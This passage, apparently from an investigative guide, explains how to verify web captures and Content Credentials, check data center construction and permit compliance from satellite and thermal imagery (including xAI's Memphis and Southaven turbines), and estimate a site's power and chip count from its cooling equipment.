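A public web archive can provide a copy made by someone with no part in the dispute, unlike the investigator's own. The best known is the Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive. Its servers fetch the page directly, so the investigator cannot edit it first. Anyone can ask it to save a page immediately, and a careful investigator would do so on 3 March as well as making a private copy.

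Relying on the archive's existing captures is riskier. Its crawlers visit some pages every day and others rarely, so if a developer changes its policy twice between visits, the archive misses the middle version. The archive may have a web page but not the PDF linked from it. Pages that depend on scripts may replay with sections missing, and a replayed page can combine text from March with an image or script saved in May. The investigator's own capture is usually better for such pages, because the investigator can check that it includes the important sentence.

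Website owners can also block the Internet Archive's crawlers or ask it to exclude their pages. A company that would benefit from hiding an old policy may therefore be able to remove the public archived copy as well as its own. An investigator who had saved the archived version would still have it, but readers could no longer check it against the Archive's copy.

Archives also depend on the honesty of whoever runs them. In January 2026 archive.today, a popular site unrelated to the Internet Archive, began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. Wikipedia's editors discussed whether to keep linking to the site, as Mitchsavl (2026) reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*. On 18 February evidence emerged that the operator had changed some archived pages, replacing one of the operator's own aliases with the name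 of the blog's owner. Two days later the editors decided to remove the almost 700,000 links to the site. One editor objected that this was the only known case of tampering and that the discussion had closed about seven hours after it was reported. The objection to Wikipedia's procedure is fair, but captures from an archive whose operator has edited some of them for a personal quarrel are poor evidence against a company that disputes what a page said. At least one editor had saved archived links to the altered pages, so others could look at the changes.

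American courts have often admitted Wayback Machine captures when an Internet Archive employee explained how the system made them. In 2022, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that a trial judge was wrong to treat a capture as accurate without such evidence. An investigator's own capture needs the same kind of evidence, and the investigator may have to testify about it. An investigator is also easier to accuse of bias than an archive.

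### When the company disputes the sentence

The matching hash and timestamp would refute a claim by the developer in the example that somebody altered the file after 3 March. If the developer claims instead that the file was false from the start, the investigator needs a copy that someone else obtained separately, such as a Wayback Machine capture from the same week or a reader's own download. A copy that the investigator gave to a colleague doesn't help, however carefully the colleague stored it.

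A cleverer reply would be that the page was real but was a draft, or a version shown only to visitors in one country. The recorded IP address and captures from several places help to check this. If the developer says that an employee published the promise by mistake, hashing cannot settle the question. That would take internal emails or the website's editing history, which a regulator may be able to demand.

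### What Content Credentials add

The investigator in this example can't protect a file from changes made before anyone found it. Content Credentials are meant to do that for photographs, videos and some other media. The device or program that creates the file attaches a signed record of its origin and edits. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta and Microsoft.

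The record contains statements, which the standard calls assertions, such as that a camera created the picture or that an editing program cropped it. One assertion must be a hash that ties the record to the file (C2PA, 2025). The camera, phone, editing program or AI image generator then signs a summary of the assertions with a private key. The signing device or program holds a certificate for that key, much as a website does, from an authority that has vetted the product. When someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program can add a new signed record and list the earlier version as an ingredient.

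A viewer can check the file by opening it in a validator, a program or website that recomputes the hash and tests the signature. SSL.com, which sells these certificates, describes the remaining steps in *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026*. The validator fetches the official list of trusted authorities, traces the signer's certificate back to one of them, checks whether that authority has revoked the certificate, and confirms the signing time from a trusted timestamp.

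If every check passes, the viewer knows that something holding that certificate signed these statements about this file. C2PA says explicitly that the credentials don't show whether the statements are true. For example, a camera will sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to detect this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional.

Most investigators will never see the credentials, because social media platforms remove them. Platforms routinely compress or resize uploads, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that any such re-encoding breaks the hash even if the picture looks identical. In October 2025, reporters posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora and carrying valid credentials to eight platforms. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social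 apps* (2025), all eight stripped the credentials, and only YouTube told users that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to click to see.

Missing credentials show almost nothing, because a forger can delete them. C2PA acknowledges that its standard does not protect against complete removal. If someone stored the credentials online beforehand, a validator can sometimes recover them using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, which is a number computed from the picture's appearance so that near-copies match. Because fingerprint matches can be inexact, C2PA recommends that a person review them.

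### The Nikon test

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025, and within about a week a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a way to bypass them. The camera has a multiple-exposure mode that combines several pictures into one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a user could include a picture from another Z6III that lacked the feature, and the camera would sign the result. Nikon had described its Content Credentials function as a beta version.

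Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. He converted the image into Nikon's raw format, inserted the data into a file from his second Z6III, and used the multiple-exposure mode on the camera that had the certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) stresses that this was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen. The signature was mathematically valid even though the camera's statement about where the picture came from was false.

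Nikon suspended the service and told users it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. The pug image should then have failed validation, but the common validators did not check for revocation by default, so they continued to approve it. When Horshack forced them to check, his images failed as they should. He told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested such an image again more than six months after the revocation. Adobe's validator showed the signature as valid and another, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. They date the revocation to November 2025. September seems more likely, because PetaPixel reported on 22 September that the images already failed a forced check, and because a November revocation would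 have been less than six months before their report of 23 April 2026.

The problem goes beyond one camera. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the standard makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons, since asking an authority about a certificate reveals that somebody is looking at the file. They also found that an attacker could replace an image's timestamp without detection. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the obvious abuse would be to make an old photograph look recent. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the location outside the protected part of the file, and when the researchers changed it, a validator displayed the false location without a warning. Someone could use the same method to make a genuine photograph of a construction site appear to come from another state, though ordinary geolocation might well expose this.

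Credentials can also stop working through age alone. An unchanged image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later. C2PA says that a credential stays valid for longer if someone adds a trusted timestamp before the signer's certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the system for journalism or legal evidence until the coalition fixes these problems. An investigator can still use a valid credential as one piece of evidence among several, after checking revocation separately and saving the validator's full output.

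### Adoption in 2026

Far more devices can sign pictures than a year or two ago. Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature in 2023, and the Pixel 10 brought it to a mass-market phone in 2025. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations in May, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sony has opened its verification service to individual photographers under paid licences (Stout, *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*), but as of December it covers only still images. Apple announced in September that the iPhone 18 Pro can sign photo data at capture. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomes the feature, having helped build similar tools from about 2011 because people kept dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake.

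The checking software is changing too. An official list of trusted authorities has replaced an interim one. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describes the interim list as frozen since 1 January 2026, though validators may still use it. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard incorporate some of Golaszewski and colleagues' suggestions, but they report that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining problems. In August, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed a new flaw in how widely used open-source validation software checks certificates (*CVE-2026-48437*, 2026).

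Platforms still fail to label much of the AI-generated content posted to them. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), a reporter posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. All except Instagram had improved since October. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* adds that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, although both companies follow the same standard. Even a correct label is of limited use to an investigator, who needs the signed record behind it.

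### Where the record begins

If a camera signs a photograph of a data center when it is taken, an investigator can check whether the file has changed since then. If the investigator instead finds an unsigned copy on social media, they can only document its integrity from the download onward, and any number of people may have handled it by then. Even perfect custody after the download can't show what happened earlier, so the investigator has to fill that gap through geolocation, corroboration or the photographer.

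People can add Content Credentials to a file long after its creation. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that the signer then vouches for the file's origin and history, and viewers have to decide how far to trust the signer. If an investigator signed an old video from a messaging app today, the signature would show who had added the record. It might reassure viewers, but it would not show that the video came straight from a camera. Signing at capture has limits too. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance, which requires secure hardware in the device.

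A policy page originates on the developer's server rather than in a camera, but the developer could sign the policy, since Young and colleagues note that the standard works for PDFs and Office documents. Anyone who kept a signed copy could then prove what the developer had published without having to show that their own capture was accurate, as they would with an unsigned page. The developer could deny the wording only by claiming that someone had stolen or misused its key.

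## Can a data center's construction and permit compliance be checked from outside?

Outsiders can check claims about the construction of a large data center fairly well, because satellites regularly photograph the site with or without the company's consent. Permit compliance is harder to check. Images show equipment, heat and the progress of the work, but an investigator has to infer whether the site is operating, why a company's announcement was wrong, and whether anyone broke the law.

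### What shows at each resolution

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. It largely determines which claims the image can test.

| Pixel width | Usual source | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, free, about every five days | Cleared land, new roads, large roofs |
| 50 cm | Commercial satellites | Types of equipment, such as substations, gas turbines, backup generators and cooling towers |
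| 30 cm or less | The sharpest commercial satellites, or aircraft | The number of fans on each cooling unit |

One Sentinel-2 pixel covers as much ground as 400 pixels in a 50-centimetre image, so a row of generators can't be distinguished from the building beside it. At 50 centimetres, an analyst can tell the two apart and can usually identify the generators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what to look for. A gas turbine has a cylindrical exhaust stack, which looks like a circle from above, and a square air filter next to it. Backup generators are smaller and plainer. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones that show up only in the sharpest images. Epoch AI uses fan counts to estimate a site's power. These patterns vary between countries. In the United Arab Emirates,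 for example, a substation may be inside a building to protect it from the heat.

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent, sharp image of one site can cost several thousand dollars. Google Earth offers older sharp images for free, but the user can't choose the date. An investigator on a small budget can watch the site with Sentinel-2 and buy a sharp image only when something changes.

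The Federation's study divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. Images from the foundation stage are worth keeping because they may show the planned layout of the rows of computer racks, which the roof will later hide. Commissioning, when the operator switches on and tests the equipment, is almost invisible in ordinary photographs, and cars in the car park show only that people are working there.

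### What permits and utility records add

Data centers in the United States normally need an air permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. Gas turbines need air permits too, though xAI and its critics have disputed whether temporary ones do. According to Epoch AI, the permit documents give at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. Besides the address and the owner's name, applications often contain blueprints and the number of buildings planned, including buildings on land that hasn't been cleared yet.

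Large technology companies often buy land and apply for permits through subsidiaries with unrelated names. GIJN's *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers* recommends looking up these subsidiaries in OpenCorporates, a free database of company records, and searching land records for other property with the same mailing address. For example, xAI's Memphis permit went to CTC Property LLC. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned compilation of documents from the dispute over that site, links the two companies through a shared mailing address in Lakeway, Texas.

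A permit describes what a company plans or is allowed to do, and those plans can change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. Backup generators are also becoming a less reliable guide to a site's size. Operators have often installed enough to power the whole site, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity. Some local governments don't put their permits online.

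Utilities can supply figures that an image doesn't show. In July 2024 the Memphis utility MLGW published a satellite image of xAI's site on which it had marked an 8-megawatt substation and the location of a future 150-megawatt one. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation about the same size as the second, and the Federation infers in its study that the third could also supply about 150 megawatts. That matches MLGW's figures, but it had already announced the extra 150 megawatts in May 2025, so this was not a blind test of the method.

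Utility records can also explain why a finished building is idle. Two data centers in Santa Clara, California, would have looked complete in a satellite image but could not get electricity. A property developer mentioned the lack of power to a Bloomberg reporter, and the city's utility confirmed it when the reporters asked.

### Khazna's announcements at Ajman

The Federation's study checks a company's announcements about a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, against dated images. Khazna, a large Middle Eastern data center developer, planned 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each there. On 15 October 2024 it announced that it had broken ground, and the images show that this was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line across the disturbed soil. A sharper image from November shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

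On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. In an image from 3 April, the foundations were unfinished and much of the eastern part of the site was still bare ground. The study concludes that the steel could not have been finished.

The April image is inconclusive on its own because it was taken 18 days before the press release, and a fast contractor could have done a lot of work in that time. The later images make the case convincing. On 28 May and 10 June, more than a month after the announcement, pale slabs, probably concrete, covered the dark foundation layer. Thin metal supports were nearing completion only around 22 August, and the eastern end still had none.

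According to the study, Khazna may not have meant the thin metal supports in the images when it referred to "steel structures". The phrase could conceivably mean steel that a factory had made but not yet delivered, which no photograph of Ajman would show. The images therefore contradict the ordinary reading of the sentence, but they can't establish what the company meant. They are even weaker evidence for the study's suggestion that the press release was optimistic or "strategically timed", since a careless press officer could have written the same sentence.

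The opening date also slipped. In October 2024 Khazna said the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. In April 2025 it said the first phase was due for completion in December 2026. These two statements are the best evidence of the delay, although "operational" and "first phase complete" may not be the same milestone. The images support them, as workers were still working on the roof on 13 November 2025. Data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the first schedule was ambitious.

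### Late projects and cold roofs

SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of energy projects, makes similar checks on a large scale. The *Financial Times* used SynMax's analysis to report in 2026 that nearly 40% of American data center projects due that year might be late. Companies denied that their projects were behind.

Both sides' positions are hard to check from a single percentage. Whether a project counts as late depends on which announced date the analyst uses, and on whether "due" means the first building or the whole campus. A company that opens one hall on time can truthfully deny a delay even if most of the site is unbuilt. The analyst also has to predict how long the remaining stages will take.

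Construction is easier to check at a single site. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight on 9 March 2026 over the cloud company Nebius's data center in Vineland, New Jersey. Industry listings showed the first two 50-megawatt buildings as operational since October 2025 and February 2026, respectively. The second building was still a steel frame with some wall panels, so an ordinary photograph was enough to show that its listing was wrong.

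The first building looked finished, with cooling equipment installed across its roof, so SynMax needed a thermal camera, which shows which surfaces are warm, to check whether it was operating. All the cooling units were cold. A 50-megawatt data center in normal use gives off roughly 50 megawatts of heat, so this is strong evidence that the building was not operating near capacity that day, though a few racks could have been running on test. SynMax has a commercial interest in finding delays because it sells these flights to customers who want to know about them, but it published the pictures.

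SynMax is less convincing when it concludes that land clearing is a very reliable sign that a project will be finished. It had detected clearing at 136 gigawatts of energy projects, only one of which had been cancelled, but many of them may be too recent to have failed yet.

Without thermal images, analysts often have to combine photographs with the company's own claims. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's note on Colossus 2, an xAI data center in Memphis. The battery facility looked complete, the turbines looked connected and there was little construction around them. From these observations and earlier posts by Elon Musk, xAI's founder, Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia chips were operational. The images made it plausible that the site was ready to run, but they didn't show the number of chips, so that figure must have depended heavily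 on Musk's posts.

### Counting the turbines in Memphis

xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in a former appliance factory in the summer of 2024, before it had enough power from the grid. It brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a group of environmental lawyers, asked the county for its records on the address that July. The county replied on 1 August that it had no construction or operating applications for the site.

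*xAI Colossus Memphis* reports satellite counts of 16 turbines on 12 June 2024, 27 in late November and 34 in February 2025. Aerial photographs taken for SELC at the end of March 2025 showed 35.

Local officials, including Memphis's mayor, said that xAI was using only 15 of its turbines. SELC then released thermal images and said that nearly all 35 were running (SELC, 2025). Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, cites the *Guardian*'s report that 33 were giving off heat.

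Heat is good but limited evidence that a turbine is running. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, so one or two of the 33 might have just shut down, but 18 would have had to do so for the mayor's figure to have been right at that moment. The images cover only that moment, and they don't show how many hours a month each turbine ran or how much it polluted. The mayor might have been repeating an out-of-date figure in good faith.

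On 2 July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department issued air permit 01156-01PC, which allows 15 turbines of one model, the Solar SMT-130. More than 15 turbines were still on site. The news report *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* gives 24, an appeal against the permit gives at least 22, and the breakdown by model in *xAI Colossus Memphis* adds up to 26. All three counts are well above 15, so the disagreement doesn't affect the comparison, but it would if they were close to the limit.

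By 19 October 2025, only 12 turbines were visible. The consultancy SemiAnalysis had also reported 12 in September, according to *xAI's new gas turbine facility* in Tom's Hardware. The Federation's study concludes that xAI was complying with its permit and had responded to complaints.

The first conclusion is right about the number of turbines. But the permit also limits emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, over each 12-month period, and Tri-State Defender reports that the turbines were to have equipment to remove these gases. Counting turbines from above can't show whether xAI meets the limit or installed the equipment. The best evidence would be the operating records xAI must send to the health department twice a year, which include fuel use, emissions, start-ups and malfunctions. These are the company's own figures, but an investigator could compare the reported running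 hours with thermal images from the same dates.

A satellite image can show that xAI has fewer turbines on site, but not whether it removed them in response to complaints. The Greater Memphis Chamber gave another reason in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, saying that xAI was removing turbines because the site now had 150 megawatts of grid power. About half of the operating turbines would stay, it said, until a second substation opened in the autumn.

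### Did the turbines need a permit?

The Federation's study says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and clearly violated them by installing 35. This appears to be a mistake. The county had no application on file in August 2024, and SELC's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) says xAI installed all 35 without any permit. The permit for 15 came a year later and was for permanent turbines. So the dispute was over whether xAI could run temporary turbines without a permit.

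xAI's side argued that it could. In a webinar that Willison quotes, a speaker making the company's case said that temporary sources could stay in place for up to 364 days a year without a permit. County officials made a similar argument. Fortune (2025) reports the reply of Patrick Anderson, an SELC lawyer, that no such exemption exists for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway.

When the health department issued the permit, it gave a different justification, saying that temporary turbines of any size were "nonroad engines". The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, points out that this category typically means things like construction equipment. The NAACP and a Memphis environmental group appealed, arguing that the legal definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine covered by federal emission standards for new stationary sources. Those standards apply to turbines that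 can burn fuel at more than 10 million British thermal units an hour, and the smallest ones in Memphis could burn about 60 million. Under the standards, a turbine mounted on a vehicle can still count as stationary.

That argument looks strong, but the local air pollution board never ruled on it. On 15 December 2025 the board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal as moot because xAI said the unpermitted turbines were gone. The October satellite image gives that statement some independent support. A month later the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that treats turbines in long-term use at one site as stationary, even if they are portable.

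An investigator could have written in April 2025 that xAI was running about 33 turbines without permits, because thermal images and county records supported every part of that claim. Writing that xAI was running them "illegally" would have meant taking a position on a legal question, and the county took the opposite position.

### Drones over Southaven

In August 2025 xAI began doing much the same in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to power Colossus 2. The state's environmental regulator had told the company in July that it would not need permits for trailer-mounted turbines that stayed for less than 12 months. According to a later lawsuit, xAI installed 27 turbines between August and December, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts.

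In late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the EPA issued its rule, Evan Simon of the news organisation Floodlight flew a thermal drone near the plant. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* used the images to show that xAI was still running unpermitted turbines, more than a dozen of them by GIJN's account. Simon needed a federal drone licence, many hours of practice, permission to use the airspace and a legal place to take off. Floodlight chose not to hire a firm because it wanted to control the chain of custody. Simon told GIJN that an ordinary thermal camera is better for reporters who can get close enough on the ground.

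Simon says that thermal imaging can show whether equipment is operating but not specific pollutants, which would take a much more expensive optical gas camera. GIJN's caption is less careful, describing the turbines in the pictures as "spewing pollution". It is safe to infer that a running gas turbine emits something, but the images don't show how much, or whether the pollution controls work.

Thermal satellites may eventually save reporters some of this trouble. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. That should be enough to tell a warm data hall from a cold one, but perhaps not to count turbines on trailers parked close together.

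On 10 March 2026 Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines for a new plant. They were to replace the temporary turbines in Floodlight's footage, though GIJN describes the approval as permission to run the temporary ones. Our Tupelo reports that xAI planned to keep using the temporary turbines until the new plant was ready, which court documents put at early 2027. The approval therefore didn't settle whether xAI had needed a permit for the turbines Simon filmed.

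The NAACP sued in April. The Justice Department and Mississippi's governor sided with xAI, and the governor argued that shutting down the turbines would harm the state's economy. On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she found the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources". She accepted that the regulator had told xAI they were exempt, but said its view didn't bind the court. *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the ruling doesn't decide whether xAI violated the Clean Air Act. The regulator's advice still affects how much blame the company deserves, and aerial observation could not have revealed it.

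Documents were also better than drones for counting turbines. In July 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported a count of 59 from the regulator's emails in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. Later that month the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI after merging with SpaceX, agreed with the state to remove 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). More turbines may have arrived between the emails and the agreement, or the emails may have been incomplete. Dated satellite images could help establish which, and would also show whether the company removes the turbines on time.

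The permit board upheld its approval of the 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on 9–10 November 2026, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. The same month, state regulators accused the company of starting construction at Southaven without the water permits it needed. Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026) says the company had told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million. Outsiders can check much of this accusation. Free Sentinel-2 images should show when land clearing began, to within a week or two if the weather was good, and the state's files should show when it issued each permit. If clearing began before the permits were issued, a lawyer would still need to determine whether that work required one.

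## How much can be inferred about the power and computing inside?

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and a data center has to remove that heat or shut down. An investigator who can measure the cooling equipment outside a building can therefore estimate how much power the computers inside could draw, and from that roughly how many chips there are. Epoch AI has published the formulas for its version of this method and described some of its mistakes.

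### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment. An air-cooled chiller blows air over coils of refrigerant, while a cooling tower lets some of its water evaporate, which removes much more heat for the same size of fan. Epoch AI used manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products to model how a unit's capacity depends on features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. The analyst counts the units and calculates:

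IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment has to remove but which IT power leaves out. A second formula gives the power that the whole site needs:

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the energy a facility uses over a period divided by the energy its computers use. Peak PUE is the same ratio for power capacity, and should be slightly higher because cooling systems use the most power on hot days. Without better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. A site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power would therefore need 120 or 140 MW in total.

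A building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling model. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model puts their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons a minute equal one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

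144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by about 0.6%, which is good evidence that the model can estimate a cooling tower's capacity from an image. It is much weaker evidence about IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building 79 MW of IT power. An analyst with only the image and the formula would have estimated more than twice that, since dividing 210.5 MW by a cooling overhead of 1.2, the most that Google's default PUE would allow, gives 175 MW. The profile doesn't explain the difference, but Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips.

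### From megawatts to chips

The next formula converts IT power into a number of chips:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for one AI chip alone. The server overhead accounts for the power used by the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the same servers, and the IT overhead accounts for the power used by computing equipment outside those servers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, the two overheads, multiplied together, come to 1.74.

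Chips differ greatly in speed, so the last step expresses the site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak performance:

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The number at the end is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which most of the largest training runs use, as far as Epoch AI knows. Nvidia's data sheet lists double that speed, for calculations that use "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. Most training doesn't use it. Using the doubled figure for one chip and the ordinary figure for the other makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

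Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power and is full of Nvidia B200 chips in GB200 servers. Each chip is rated at 1,200 watts and can do 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second without sparsity.

1,200 W × 1.74 = 2,088 W for each chip with its share of other equipment

100 MW / 2,088 W = about 47,900 chips

47,900 × 5 × 10¹⁵ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = about 121,000 H100-equivalents

According to Epoch AI, about 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For this building, that means:

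| | IT power | B200 chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate divided by 1.4 | 71 MW | 34,200 | 86,000 |
| Central estimate | 100 MW | 47,900 | 121,000 |
| Estimate multiplied by 1.4 | 140 MW | 67,000 | 169,000 |

The top of the range is almost twice the bottom, and about one estimate in five should fall outside it.

Using the table also requires knowing which chip is inside. Epoch AI usually has to infer this from its estimates of which chips each company has bought, allowing about three months between sale and use. Epoch AI estimates that three buildings at Omaha have the same IT power but very different amounts of computing. The first, which opened in about April 2024, has an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third, which probably opened in June 2026 with newer Google chips, has about 111,000.

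*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, misjudging the chips' age by one year causes a larger error than the factor of 1.4. A facility's opening date doesn't always establish the chips' age, since an operator can replace old chips without changing anything outside.

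### Three figures for the same cluster

A company may disclose the type and number of its chips, which gives a more reliable estimate than the cooling, but the wording still needs careful reading. In a filing to US regulators before selling shares to the public, SpaceX described the first group of chips at Colossus 2 as "approximately 110,000 GB200 processors" with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes "compute power" to mean the power of the AI servers. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.4 would bring the total facility power to about 335 MW. A newspaper could accurately report any of these three figures as the cluster's power.

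"GB200 processors" is ambiguous too. A GB200 contains two B200 chips, although people in the industry often use the name for one. If SpaceX meant 110,000 pairs, 210 MW would provide only about 955 watts per chip. That is less than the chip's own rating, and the rest of the server needs power too, so SpaceX almost certainly meant 110,000 single chips.

Epoch AI believes this cluster was online by 19 October 2025, and notes that earlier posts by Elon Musk support that timing. The posts and the filing both come from the company, so they are not independent. The filing is better evidence because a false statement in a share offering can have serious legal consequences.

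### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch AI has been able to compare its model's estimates with a known cooling capacity at two sites, and both estimates were very close to it. At other sites, it used a different reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, and the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value.

This range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, and a model usually does better on the data used to tune it than on new cases. Some of the reference values are also estimates.

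Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice or half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI says it has not seen an error that large in practice. But the Federation of American Scientists points out that a satellite image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning. Its study of Colossus 1 reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. That range includes the published figure, but it is wide enough to include many wrong figures too. For a new site, the factor of 1.4 is a more realistic guide than the 77% to 118% range.

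Even a rough estimate can refute a large exaggeration. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's satellite analysis had found only 350 MW of cooling. If that estimate was too low by a factor of 1.4, the true capacity was 490 MW. Even an error of a factor of two, which the specifications allow, would bring it only to 700 MW. Cooling equipment can remove more heat in cold weather, but reaching 1 gigawatt would have required almost three times the estimated capacity. Using a different measure of power wouldn't explain the difference either.

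The site did grow quickly afterwards. Epoch AI's later timeline, which relies on the SpaceX filing, puts its IT power at 490 MW in April and 946 MW in mid-June. Cooling equipment in the June images suggested about 850 MW, and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Epoch AI already had the filing's figures, so this was not a blind test, but the two estimates were similar and consistent with the company's figures.

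Forecasts are less reliable. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in February 2026 and that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would do so in July. Epoch AI later estimated that Colossus 2 probably reached that level between April and June, and Abilene in about November. Delays of a few months are unsurprising in construction, so an analyst shouldn't report forecast capacity as computing a company already has.

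### Six estimates for a building in Abilene

The Abilene site has eight large buildings, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Epoch AI estimated the site's power from six sources. Some gave the power directly, while for others it had to be inferred from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

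This was a judgement about the sources rather than an average, since the midpoint of the range is about 165 MW. The choice fits other evidence from the site. Crusoe, the site's developer, had reported 103 MW of IT power per building, and dividing 147 by 103 gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the default of 1.4. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts about 50,000 chips in the first building, or 2,060 watts of IT power per chip, close to the 2,088 watts in the example above.

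On 10 September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, with a combined capacity of 618 MW, exactly six times 103 MW. The match supports Epoch AI's reading of the figures, but it is weak evidence of the buildings' actual power capacity, because Oracle may have multiplied the same design figure that Crusoe had reported.

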